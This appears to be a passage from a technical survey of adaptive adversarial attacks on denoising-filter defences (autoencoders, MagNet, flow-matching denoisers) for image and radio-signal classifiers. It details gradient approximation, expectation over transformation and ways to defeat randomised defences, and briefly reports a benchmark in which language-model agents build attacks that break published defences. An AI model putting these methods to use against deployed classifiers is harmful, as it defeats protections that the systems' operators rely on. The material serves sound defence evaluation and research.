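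Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker estimate gradients through a filter whose derivatives are missing. The attacker runs the real filter $F$ on the input $x$, but replaces it with a smooth function when computing the gradient. The simplest substitute is the identity, because a filter that preserves clean inputs has $F(x)\approx x$. The attacker then evaluates the classifier's gradient at $F(x)$ and uses it to change $x$. Each step is slightly wrong, but many steps can still move the input across the decision boundary. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019), a software toolbox for testing defences against such attacks, reduced the substitution to one line of code.

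Thermometer encoding, one of the defences Athalye and colleagues broke, records which of a series of thresholds each pixel value exceeds. An earlier attack designed for these discrete values left accuracy at 50%. Athalye and colleagues replaced the hard thresholds with smooth ramps when calculating gradients, and accuracy fell to 1% under a perturbation half as large.

The identity is a poor substitute for a filter that changes its input a lot. In the linear analysis, it gives the direction $w$, as the oblivious attack does. Against the projection with $s=0.01$, the attack would keep only 1% of its effect, when 10% is possible. Consistent with this, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the identity substitute as ineffective against diffusion-based filters.

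Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) exploited this weakness in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*. They designed image filters that are random, non-differentiable and far from the identity, but that preserve the classifier's answers on clean images. Attack success stayed below 7% even after 10,000 rounds of BPDA with averaging over the randomness. This shows that the identity approximation fails on these filters, but a small perturbation might still work, and an attacker could look for one using a closer smooth approximation.

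Most autoencoders have differentiable layers, so an attacker can compute gradients through them without a substitute function. This has been harder for filters with many steps, because storing every intermediate result takes so much memory. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a test that replaced the filter with the identity function in the gradient calculation for this reason. But *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) gives a way to compute exact gradients with memory that doesn't grow with the number of steps.

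An attack can fail even with exact gradients, so Athalye and colleagues list warning signs: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random search finds perturbations that the gradient attack misses, or a much larger perturbation budget doesn't bring success close to 100%. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports a budget check on two denoising filters for images of web-shop pages. The attack used exact gradients through the filters and could change each pixel by half the brightness range. This is enough to turn any page uniformly grey, so accuracy should have fallen to the level of guessing. On ten pages, it fell to 30% with one filter and 35% with the other, so the attack was still missing perturbations unless guessing scores about that well.

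### Random filters

A random filter, such as one that adds noise before the autoencoder, can return different outputs for the same recording. *DIGN* (2026), an image study, assumes an attacker who knows the weights and the noise distribution but cannot control the noise. The attacker must therefore choose one perturbation that works across new random draws of the noise.

The gradient for a single draw $\xi$ points partly in a direction that only helps against that draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages it out. The attacker computes

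$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L_{\xi_i}(x,y),$$

where $L_{\xi_i}$ is the loss of the combined system for draw $\xi_i$, and takes an ordinary PGD step. The parts of the gradient that the draws share remain, while the random error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Carlini and colleagues note that a moderate number of draws is often enough, even when the number of possible draws is enormous. They also advise researchers to check that the attack works with the randomness fixed, since failure there usually means that the attack itself is faulty.

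Attackers can defeat many random defences without averaging over several random draws at each step. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated published attacks on five image defences with one draw per step. After they adjusted the step size and number of steps, the attacks succeeded between 96.1% and 100% of the time. PGD uses a new draw at each step, so a long run averages over many draws.

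Averaging over the random draws doesn't recover the attack's full strength when the draws differ greatly. In the linear analysis, the best fixed perturbation achieves an average shift of $e\lVert\bar A^\top w\rVert$, where $\bar A$ is the average Jacobian. An attacker who can predict each draw does at least as well and usually better. Liu and Wei measured a large gap for a diffusion model on small photographs, with accuracy of 71.9% under ordinary PGD, 59.3% with averaging and 23.7% when the attacker knew the exact random numbers. They treat the gap as gradient masking rather than real robustness. That seems too harsh if the defender can keep the random numbers secret, although a better averaging attack might close part of the gap.

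Keeping the classifier accurate despite the noise can also cancel the protection the noise provides. Gao and colleagues prove this in a model where each input is a single number, normally distributed around $-1$ or $+1$ with variance 1, and the defence adds a random number with mean 1. Their formulas give the following results for an attack of size 0.5 and added noise of variance 1.

| Classifier | Correct without an attack | Of these, still correct under attack | Correct under attack, of all inputs |
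|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, boundary refitted | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, refitted, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness only on inputs that were classified correctly before the attack. By that measure, the noise helps at first, but the benefit disappears as the classifier adapts. If robustness is measured over all inputs, the noise never helps in this example.

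Fresh randomness also gives an attacker a new chance with each attempt. If a perturbation works on one draw in ten, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness where possible, partly for this reason. Repeated attempts help a radio attacker who needs to disrupt only one packet out of many.

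### Attacks without the filter's gradient

An attacker who can query the combined system can attack it without knowing its derivatives. Comparing the scores for $x+hv$ and $x-hv$ shows whether moving in direction $v$ helps, and a large enough $h$ spans the flat regions of a quantised filter. Averaging the scores from repeated queries reduces the effect of randomness. If the system returns only labels, the attacker can search along the class boundary instead, which takes more queries.

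A transfer attack needs no queries because the attacker computes the perturbation through a smooth copy of the filter. The more closely the direction of the copy's $B^\top w$ matches that of the real filter's $A^\top w$, the better the attack works. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations through one diffusion-based image filter and applied them to eight others, including blurring, JPEG compression and other diffusion models. With each pixel changed by at most 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. Perturbations computed through weak filters transferred poorly to the stronger diffusion filters, which could remove much of what the weak ones let through. All the filters fed the same classifier, which the attacker had, so the result applies only to attackers who lack the filter but have the classifier.

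## Experiments in which the attacker targets the autoencoder

Researchers have attacked autoencoder filters most directly on images, not radio signals. They mostly used three public sets of small images, each with ten classes: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The main experiments date from 2014 to 2021 and are out of date as research on image defences. They still matter for radio because radio filters have the same basic design and the clearest radio test, Zhang and colleagues' joint attack, involved a detector, not a filter.

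The attack method used on images applies unchanged to I/Q samples. Software computes gradients through a filter the same way for both kinds of data, and an attacker who wants to train a copy of the filter can download RML2016.10a as easily as MNIST. The perturbation sizes from image experiments don't carry over, because pictures of digits have plain backgrounds and no receiver noise, and the attacker can set every pixel exactly. Defending an image classifier is also easier in one respect, since the defender doesn't have to set a detection threshold for a changing SNR.

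### A filter that made attacks easier

In 2014 Gu and Rigazio found that autoencoders removed at least 90% of the errors an oblivious attacker caused on MNIST. They then joined each autoencoder to its classifier and attacked the pair as one network. For each digit $x$, they looked for the perturbation $r$ that minimised

$$c\,\|r\|_2+L(x+r,l),$$

where $L$ is the loss for the label $l$ that the attacker wants. They used one constant $c$ for the whole dataset and chose it to give the smallest average perturbation that still caused about 99% errors. The table gives the average distortion the attack needed. Its last column is for the remedy they proposed, a classifier with a penalty on its derivatives and no autoencoder.

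| Classifier | Alone | With autoencoder in front | With derivative penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 100 units per layer | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| Fully connected, 200 units per layer | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Built on an autoencoder's features | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

All four classifiers became easier to fool with an autoencoder in front of them. The paper defines distortion as the mean of the squared pixel changes, but the reported values only make sense as the square root of that mean. Over 784 pixels, a root mean square of 0.084 gives a Euclidean distance of 2.4, which is much nearer to what later attacks on such digits needed than the distance of about 8 implied by a mean square of 0.084. On that reading, the attacker needed 4.6 to 8.0 dB less perturbation power when an autoencoder was present.

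Gu and Rigazio attribute this weakness to training the autoencoder to reproduce pixels without regard to the classification task. They argue that this gives the combined network more "blind-spots", regions close to an ordinary digit where it assigns the wrong label. An autoencoder trained only on Gaussian noise had the same weakness, although they don't report the distortions needed to fool it, so training on adversarial examples can't be the only cause.

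They call the classifier with the derivative penalty a Deep Contractive Network. If $h_0$ is the input, $h_j$ the output of layer $j$ and $y$ the network's final output for a digit with label $t$, training minimises

$$L(t,y)+\sum_j\lambda_j\left\|\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}}\right\|_2$$

summed over the training digits. By the chain rule, the derivative of the whole network is the product of the layers' derivatives, so keeping each of them small keeps the product small. Penalising the product directly would restrict the network less, but Gu and Rigazio considered it too expensive to compute.

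The penalty raised the distortion an attack needed by 8% to 27% and lowered clean accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Adding Gaussian noise to every layer during training was simpler and achieved much of the same gain. In the 200-unit network, it raised the necessary distortion from 0.087 to 0.099, compared with 0.102 for the penalty, and clean accuracy was the same.

### MagNet and its defeat

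*MagNet*, which Meng published in 2017, combines detectors with a filter called the reformer. Against oblivious attackers, it rejected or correctly classified more than 99% of attacked digits for nine of the ten attacks tested, and more than 75% of attacked photographs for all ten. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on clean digits and from 90.6% to 86.8% on clean photographs.

Meng didn't claim that *MagNet* could resist an attacker with its parameters. When the attack took the reformer into account, every adversarial example fooled it. The proposed answer was to train eight reformers and pick one at random for each input. To make the eight differ, Meng trained them together on

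$$\sum_i \mathrm{MSE}\big(x,F_i(x)\big)-\alpha\sum_i \mathrm{MSE}\big(F_i(x),\bar F(x)\big),\qquad \alpha=0.2,$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, $F_i$ is the $i$-th autoencoder and $\bar F$ is the average of their outputs. The first sum rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards disagreement.

Meng tested random selection among eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10, with the detectors removed. Accuracy was almost zero when the attacker had prepared for the autoencoder in use, and between 90.5% and 94.1% when the attacker had prepared for a different one. Random selection gave about 81%, because the attacker had prepared for the wrong autoencoder seven times in eight and accuracy in those cases averaged about 92.5%. The protection therefore depended on the attacker preparing for only one autoencoder at a time.

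Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, prepared for many. Their attacker had the classifier's parameters and knew how *MagNet* worked, but had none of the defender's 16 autoencoders. They trained 32 of their own and searched for a single perturbed picture $x'$ that defeated all of them, by minimising

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\sum_j\ell_j(x')+d\sum_j\max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big).$$

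Here $\ell_j$ measures how far the classifier is from giving the attacker's chosen label after reformer $j$ has processed the picture. Detector $j$ gives the picture a score $D_j$ and rejects it if that score exceeds $\tau_j$. The attack set $c$ and $d$ together by binary search and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent on each picture.

The attackers required the classifier to score the wrong label higher by a margin, and they set their copies of the detectors to reject 1% of normal pictures, where the defender's rejected 0.1%. A picture that got past all 32 of these stricter copies was then likely to get past the defender's originals.

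| Dataset | Success against *MagNet* | Mean distortion, no defence | Mean distortion, *MagNet* | Extra power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 | 2.7 dB |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 3.5 dB |

The last column converts the rise in distortion into a rise in power, which is proportional to the square of amplitude. Against *MagNet*, the attacker needed 1.9 times the power on digits and 2.25 times on photographs. In free space, a jammer 100 m from the receiver could make up the difference by moving to about 73 m or 67 m. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the equivalent figures for a radio filter. Carlini and Wagner also say they didn't tune the attack and that tuning would have lowered the distortion.

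They also attacked APE-GAN, a similar filter that uses a generative adversarial network instead of an autoencoder and trains on FGSM examples. This time they had the defender's network and ran the usual attack on the combined system. The attack always succeeded, with distortion rising from 2.04 to 2.17 (0.5 dB) on digits and from 0.43 to 0.72 (4.5 dB) on photographs.

APE-GAN's "cleaned" pictures were further from the originals than the attacked pictures were, with an average distance of 5.8 against 4.3. Filtering made the faint lines drawn by the attack more pronounced. The attacker had found changes that the filter amplifies, and the oblivious attacks used to train the filter had not contained such changes. Some of the 5.8 may be ordinary reconstruction error, but Carlini and Wagner don't report how far APE-GAN moves a clean picture.

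An attacker may not need to know about *MagNet* to get past it. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations using only the undefended classifier and an attack called EAD. EAD works like the Carlini-Wagner attack but also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which removes small changes to unimportant pixels and leaves a few large ones. About 90% of the attacked digits and 80% of the attacked photographs got past *MagNet*, compared with 10% and 52% for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

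These numbers warrant caution because Lu and colleagues couldn't reproduce Meng's results and trained their own *MagNet*, which may have been weaker. It is also unclear how much distortion the successful attacks needed. Lu and colleagues list a Euclidean distortion of 2.80 and a sum of absolute changes of 0.43 for one of the best attacks on digits, but the sum can never be smaller than the Euclidean distortion. Still, the experiment undermines the idea that resistance to a few standard attacks shows resistance to oblivious attackers in general. On radio signals, the nearest equivalent of EAD would concentrate the perturbation in a few strong samples.

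### Why the filters hurt in one study and helped in the other

The attacker needed a perturbation 5 to 8 dB weaker with Gu and Rigazio's filters in place than without them, but about 3 dB stronger with *MagNet*. Analysing the filter and classifier as one system can explain both results, because a filter can either shrink or stretch a perturbation along the directions the classifier responds to. The cause of the difference is hard to identify because the two studies differ in several ways.

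Differences in the attacker's task explain part of the difference in distortion. Gu and Rigazio's attacker had the actual autoencoder and faced no detector. Carlini and Wagner's attacker had to defeat 32 autoencoders and their detectors with some margin, which required some of the extra distortion. An attacker with *MagNet*'s parameters would presumably need less. But this can't be the whole explanation, because APE-GAN also raised the distortion, even though its attacker had full access to the defence and faced no detector.

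The shape of the networks may matter more. Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder was fully connected, so each output pixel could add up small changes from all over the picture. *MagNet*'s autoencoder for photographs had three convolutional layers with 3-by-3 filters, so each output pixel depended on a patch of at most 7 by 7. Among the radio defences, the fully linear power-allocation filter resembles Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder more than *MagNet*'s, so if this is right, it would be the first to check for added vulnerability.

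The attacks also differed in quality. The Carlini-Wagner attack runs a separate binary search for each picture, which usually finds smaller perturbations than using one constant for the whole dataset. Gu and Rigazio's convolutional classifier needed a Euclidean distortion of about 2.7 without a defence, while Carlini and Wagner's undefended digit classifiers needed 1.6 to 2.0. If the cruder search overestimated the necessary distortion more for the bare classifiers than for those paired with autoencoders, it made the autoencoders look more harmful than they were. The autoencoders' harm in 2014 is therefore less certain than the table suggests, but neither study supports the large gains seen with oblivious attacks.

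### Choosing a defence at random

Some defenders accept that an informed attacker can beat any single autoencoder, so they try to make the defence hard to predict. Work by one group at Purdue University shows this shift. In *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction*, Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2018) did not consider informed attackers, which they judged highly unlikely. They reported that a denoising autoencoder raised average accuracy on MNIST under FGSM from 13.76% to 95.55% across perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.5.

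In *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression*, Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal (2021) tested a denoising autoencoder on CIFAR-10 against Carlini-Wagner attacks. Accuracy was 87.8% when the attacker was unaware of the autoencoder, but only 7.35% when the attacker had full knowledge of the system and adapted the attack to it. The same adaptive perturbations did little harm when the defender replaced or removed the autoencoder. Accuracy was 89.83% with no filter and between 80% and 84% with the other defences tested.

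They therefore proposed that the defender keep five options and choose one at random for each test. The options were no defence, the denoising autoencoder, a plain autoencoder whose compressed output goes to a specially trained classifier, the two autoencoders in series, and a classifier that reads the denoising autoencoder's bottleneck directly. The attacker had all five but didn't know which one the defender would choose.

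An attacker can respond by averaging the gradients of all five. Mahfuz and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST:

| Attack on all five options at once | No defence | Denoising autoencoder | In series | Bottleneck only | Plain autoencoder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 82.8% | 76.7% | 79.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 79.9% |
| DeepFool | 30.5% | 17.4% | 35.6% | 15.8% | 40.9% | 28.0% |

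Mahfuz and colleagues' guide to building such a set of defences uses only the Carlini-Wagner results, in which choosing a defence at random looks very strong, with 80% of pictures still labelled correctly. An attacker would use DeepFool instead, which reduces accuracy to 28%. The two attacks were equally effective against any single defence, leaving accuracy at 7% to 11%, so the gap comes from how well each attack handles several defences at once. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no limit on the size of the perturbation, so the 80% result means that its search failed, and a longer or better search would probably succeed. Mahfuz and colleagues allowed it 400 iterations, while Carlini and Wagner had used 10,000 against *MagNet*.

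DeepFool doesn't limit the size of its perturbations either, and may have used larger ones, so the 28% doesn't show that the random choice is useless. The random choice could still force an attacker to use more power. A fair test would hold the perturbation power constant and compare the random choice with each single defence.

Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, suggest replacing the autoencoder with another version. Their autoencoder is trained so that the classifier's probabilities for its output $F(x)$ match those for $x$, even if the two images look different. Against an oblivious attacker, which they call "grey-box", it restored a strong CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 0% to about 80%, compared with 16.5% for an ordinary autoencoder trained on squared error.

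An attacker with access to both the classifier and the autoencoder cut accuracy to almost 0%. Vacanti and Van Looveren then replaced the autoencoder with a copy saved earlier in the same training run. Accuracy on the same attacked images rose to 67.59% for Carlini-Wagner and 73.87% for SLIDE, which changes only the pixels with the largest gradients. They propose taking a vote among several saved versions.

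These experiments don't test an attacker who has prepared for several versions of the defence, which is the kind of attacker that defeated *MagNet*. Their informed attacker also didn't account for the complete system, which uses the classifier's answer on the filtered input only if it differs too much from the answer on the unfiltered input. Otherwise, the system keeps the unfiltered answer. The attack fooled the classifier after filtering but left it about 91% accurate without filtering. An attacker who understood the system would look for a perturbation that gives the same wrong label with and without filtering, which would fool the classifier and keep the two answers close enough to avoid detection.

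As described earlier, secretly changing which bytes the Magika malware classifier reads made attacks transfer much less often. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* also reports that an attacker who trains several substitute models with different settings, and attacks them all, gets the success rate back above 90%. The attacker needs computing time to train these models, but small radio autoencoders would need little.

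### Adaptive testing in recent work

Image researchers now expect a new defence to be tested against attacks designed for it, and most defences have done badly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a decade of defences being proposed and broken, including an evaluation that broke all thirteen of the 2018–2020 defences it examined. The paper concludes that no current defence combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness.

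*Keep It Real* (2025) is a good example of what a thorough test of a filter involves. The filters are neural networks that compress a picture and rebuild it, much as an autoencoder does. The paper complains of a "lack of honest effort" by researchers attacking their own defences, and uses four attacks:

- treating the filter as the identity when computing gradients;
- training another network to imitate the filter, and taking gradients through the imitation;
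- attacking the compression alone, without regard to the classifier;
- for filters with an adjustable setting for how realistic the output looks, taking gradients at whichever setting makes the attack on the real one most effective.

The paper then reports the most damaging attack on each design. All but the last of these attacks would apply directly to a radio autoencoder, and the last would apply to any filter with an adjustable strength.

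Some recent filters keep much of their accuracy under attack. *DRIFT* (2025) reports 60.19% for one image classifier under PGD with gradient approximation and averaging, and 58.73% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with each pixel changed by up to 4/255. Both figures are far above *MagNet*'s near-zero accuracy against informed attackers. But the attacks ran for only 40 steps, while *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used between 100 and 10,000 as needed, so it is unclear whether the accuracy would hold in a longer run.

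Most of this work assumes an attacker with full access. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes adaptive attacks that use only queries as largely unexplored, and breaks a leading defence that alters a classifier's output scores without changing its labels. A radio attacker is more likely to be limited to queries, so this gap matters more for radio than for images.

Designing an adaptive attack used to take an expert, so defenders had some reason to hope that attackers wouldn't bother. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models could design such attacks unaided. The agent that did best on textbook-style defences broke 75% of them but only 13% of real published ones, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. These figures are from March 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since.

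### Signs that a test was too weak

A reader can often tell from the published numbers that an attack wasn't working properly. The autoencoder papers contain several results that suggest this, though each could have another cause.

| Warning sign | Example | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is higher under attack than without one | Meng's mismatched autoencoders: 90.5% to 94.1% under attack, about 89% on clean photographs | Meng may have attacked only photographs that the classifier had got right |
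| A larger perturbation does less harm | *MagNet* on photographs: 76.3% at a Euclidean limit of 0.25, 83.3% at 0.5 | The detectors catch larger perturbations, and rejections count as correct |
| A higher limit changes nothing | Vacanti and Van Looveren's simpler CIFAR-10 classifier: about 75.5% under FGSM at $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | The software may stop at the smallest step that fools the bare classifier |
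| An attacker who knows less does more harm | Sahay and colleagues in 2018: 95.55% if the attacker knows the classifier's design, 78.37% if not | The filter's training examples came from the same design as the better-informed attacker's |
| A usually stronger attack does less harm than a weaker one | Mahfuz and colleagues: 79.9% under Carlini-Wagner, 28.0% under DeepFool | DeepFool may have used larger perturbations |

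Even where the other cause is responsible, the published accuracy is too high. An attacker with a limit of 0.5 can stay at 0.25 and evade *MagNet*'s detectors, so the true accuracy at 0.5 can't be higher than at 0.25. Likewise, an attacker who knows a classifier's design can ignore that knowledge and use whichever attack works better, so 78.37% is the more realistic figure for the 2018 filter.

Carlini and colleagues give a rule that deals with most of these cases. An input counts as safe only if it survives every attack tried, and results are averaged over inputs afterwards. Under this rule, the random choice among five defences would score no more than 28%. Carlini and colleagues also advise against relying on FGSM alone and against testing only with the attack used in training. The evaluation of the 2018 filter fell short on both counts, since the filter was trained on FGSM and tested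 only against FGSM and a closely related attack. Testing with both PGD and BIM adds little, because the two are nearly identical.

Some of their checks need more than the published numbers. For example, doubling the number of steps shouldn't make an attack more successful; if it does, the original run was too short. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats a large gap between accuracy under FGSM and under AutoAttack as another warning sign, and reports such a gap in two published defences. One of the two also kept some accuracy under PGD when the perturbation had no size limit. Carlini and colleagues point out that a defence can pass all such checks and still be useless, so passing them is weaker evidence about the quality of a test than failing them.

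Sometimes a programming error makes the gradient uninformative. SABRE, a defence accepted at a leading security conference in 2024, showed clear signs of an uninformative gradient. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced them to a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced the accuracy under attack to 0%. SABRE's designers changed the defence three times in response, and Carlini broke each new version by changing a single line or, in the last case, adding a minus sign.

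Bugs like that are easier to find by watching the attack run than by reading its final score. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) proposes six measurements of the attack's progress, each of which detects one way a gradient attack can fail. Two of the six failures were previously unknown and affected many popular attack programs. The measurements exposed faulty evaluations of image, audio and malware classifiers. Of these, audio is the closest to I/Q data, since both are waveforms sampled in time.

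## Diffusion and flow-matching denoisers in place of autoencoders

The designer of a denoising autoencoder usually fixes the type and strength of the corruption before training. Diffusion and flow-matching models learn to remove Gaussian noise at every strength, from almost none to so much that nothing of the input remains. Researchers developed these models to generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. As a filter, such a model starts from the received input instead, and the user chooses how much noise to remove and can change that setting without retraining. Training needs no adversarial examples.

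Some of these denoisers have resisted informed attackers much better than *MagNet* did on images, although the first published accuracy figures were too high. Nobody has yet tested them as rigorously on radio signals.

### Training one network for many noise levels

Flow matching trains a network on mixtures of a clean recording $x$ and Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t=t\,x+(1-t)\,\varepsilon,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

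The mixture is pure noise at $t=0$ and the clean recording at $t=1$. As $t$ grows, it moves in a straight line with velocity

$$v=x-\varepsilon=\frac{x-x_t}{1-t}.$$

In the version that Liu and colleagues use for radio signals, the network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and returns an estimate $x_\theta$ of the clean recording. The same formula turns this estimate into a predicted velocity $v_\theta=(x_\theta-x_t)/(1-t)$, and training minimises

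$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\|v_\theta-v\|^2=\mathbb{E}\,\frac{\|x_\theta-x\|^2}{(1-t)^2}.$$

The second form follows because $x_t$ cancels when one velocity is subtracted from the other. This form is the squared error of a denoising autoencoder trained on Gaussian noise of random strength, weighted more heavily when the noise is weak. An error at $t=0.85$ counts four times as much as the same error at $t=0.7$.

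The arguments for and against autoencoder filters largely apply to diffusion and flow-matching denoisers too. At each noise level, the best denoiser still moves the input towards regions where data is denser, regardless of labels, and Gaussian noise still rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose.

The user picks a start time, which is the value of $t$ given to the network for its input. For a recording of unit power, a start time of 0.700 corresponds to noise about 4 dB below the signal, 0.850 to about 12 dB and 0.900 to about 16 dB. A lower start time means heavier filtering.

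### A flow-matching denoiser for 24 modulation types

Liu and colleagues cut each recording of 1,024 I/Q samples into 64 segments and turn each segment into 32 features. Another layer expands these to 256, and a six-layer Transformer relates the segments before a linear layer rebuilds the waveform. The design comes from JiT, an image generator. The 64 segments of 32 features make 2,048 numbers, as many as the recording contains, so the network doesn't have to compress its input, even though Liu and colleagues call the first layers a bottleneck. Any ability to remove perturbations must therefore come from the noise training.

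The recording passes through the denoiser once, with no added noise, and the output goes to a residual network that assigns one of 24 labels. As Liu and colleagues describe the procedure, the recording enters at full strength, although the denoiser was trained on signals multiplied by $t$. The signal is therefore about 18% stronger than in training at a start time of 0.850, and 43% stronger at 0.700. This mismatch may cause some of the loss of clean accuracy under heavy filtering.

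The tests used the 10 dB recordings from RML2018.01A. These are some of the accuracies with the denoiser in place:

| Attack | Start time 0.700 | Start time 0.850 | Start time 0.900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.69% | 70.00% | 80.39% |
| PGD, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 38.97% | 42.30% | 37.89% |
| PGD, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 36.70% | 37.10% | 34.07% |
| AutoAttack, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 32.33% | 46.73% | 49.30% |
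| BIM with momentum (MIM), $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 39.40% | 34.60% | 29.50% |
| BIM with momentum (MIM), $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 28.83% | 22.83% | 19.17% |
| DeepFool, five steps | 34.22% | 60.12% | 71.50% |
| Carlini-Wagner, nine steps | 36.33% | 61.25% | 70.67% |

Liu and colleagues chose 0.850 for their main comparison. They say they chose it without information about the attack, but they also say they considered accuracy under attack, so the choice was partly based on the test results.

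They compared the denoiser with adversarial training, which fine-tuned the classifier on PGD examples with $\varepsilon=0.16$. They report the gains as relative percentages, which look larger than the differences in percentage points. The denoiser's clean accuracy was 10.20% higher, which puts the fine-tuned classifier at about 63.5%, or 6.5 points below the denoiser. Under PGD the relative gain was at least 20.58%, or about seven points at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The relative gain was at least 42.91% under AutoAttack but as low as 4.09% under MIM.

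Training the denoiser took 1.21 GPU-hours, compared with 14.68 for adversarial training. Both ran for 200 passes through the data, but adversarial training also has to compute new perturbations throughout training. A defender who already has a classifier could therefore add the denoiser with little extra training compute, though this doesn't show how robust the denoiser is.

### Signs that the attacks ignored the denoiser

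At a start time of 0.700, accuracy was higher under PGD with $\varepsilon=0.1$ (38.97%) than without an attack (37.69%). This is a familiar warning sign of a weak test, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Nearly all the PGD accuracies are multiples of 1/3,000, which suggests 3,000 test recordings and a margin of error of almost two points. Several of the clean accuracies are not, so they may come from a different set of recordings.

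AutoAttack's result is harder to explain that way. AutoAttack combines four attacks, two of them refined versions of PGD, and counts a recording as safe only if all four fail, yet it left accuracy at 0.850, more than four points higher than PGD did. AutoAttack selects perturbations that fool the network it is attacking. If that network was the classifier without the denoiser, the perturbations were not selected to survive denoising and could easily do less harm than PGD's.

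The MIM results also support this. Each MIM step continues partly in the direction of earlier steps, which makes the perturbation more likely to transfer to other networks. At 0.850 and $\varepsilon=0.2$, MIM left an accuracy of 22.83%, while BIM, the same attack without momentum, left 35.40%. Better transfer matters most when the attacker computes the perturbation on a different system from the one that receives it. Liu and colleagues also attribute MIM's success to transferable perturbations.

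As in Han and colleagues' detection tests, DeepFool had a tiny overshoot (here 0.0001) and the Carlini-Wagner attack a small margin (0.5). A denoiser can easily undo such perturbations if they cross the class boundary of the classifier alone, which would explain why accuracy stayed above 60% at 0.850. If the attacks had targeted the boundary of the combined denoiser and classifier, the perturbed recordings would have been misclassified even after denoising. Five or nine steps may have been too few to cross that boundary, but the same settings cut the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy to 30.16% and 32.12%.

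Together, these results suggest that Liu and colleagues computed the perturbations on the classifier and only then applied the denoiser. They define the attacker's problem in terms of the classifier alone but don't say whether any gradient passed through the denoiser.

If the inference is right, the comparison with adversarial training is probably unfair. DeepFool perturbations that barely fool the original classifier would be unlikely to halve the accuracy of a retrained one, so the researchers presumably attacked the retrained classifier directly. That attacker would then have known the whole defence, while the attacker facing the denoiser knew only the classifier behind it.

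An attack on the combined system would have been easy to run. The denoiser is a single deterministic pass through differentiable layers, so PGD can use its exact gradient without averaging or a substitute function. Until someone runs this attack, the 42.30% and 46.73% are best read as accuracies against an oblivious attacker.

### Other generative defences for radio

A denoiser can also be the generator in a generative adversarial network. In *Robust Generative Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Intelligent Modulation Recognition*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues use a generator that compresses and rebuilds the recording much as a convolutional autoencoder does. They train it to minimise the squared error against the clean recording and to produce signals that the discriminator classifies as real.

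The full defence works as follows:

1. Extract the fastest-varying component of the recording, amplify it, and use the classifier's scores for the result to estimate the probability $\mu$ of an attack.
2. Rebuild the recording with the generator.
3. Measure the power of whatever the generator removed, and add random noise of the same power to the rebuilt recording.
4. Give the original recording to an ordinary classifier and the rebuilt one to a classifier trained on rebuilt PGD examples.
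5. Average the two answers, with weight $1-\mu$ on the first and $\mu$ on the second.

The added noise is meant to destroy any remaining pattern in the perturbation. Its strength adjusts automatically, because the generator removes more from an attacked recording than from a clean one.

The tests used ten modulation types from RML2016.10b at an SNR of 10 dB. The attacker was oblivious to the defence and had no access to the classifier, so it computed perturbations on three other networks and relied on transfer. With $\varepsilon=0.0015$, about 6.5 dB below the noise by the paper's conversion, the strongest attack reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy by 64.91%. Under this attack, the defence improved accuracy by 10.78% over adversarial training and by 15.02% over training on noisy copies.

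Clean accuracy was 99.63%, compared with 81.61% and 88.71% for those two alternatives. But the researchers appear to have tested only recordings that the original classifier had labelled correctly. If so, the 99.63% means that the defence almost never changed a correct label, not that it could identify nearly every signal.

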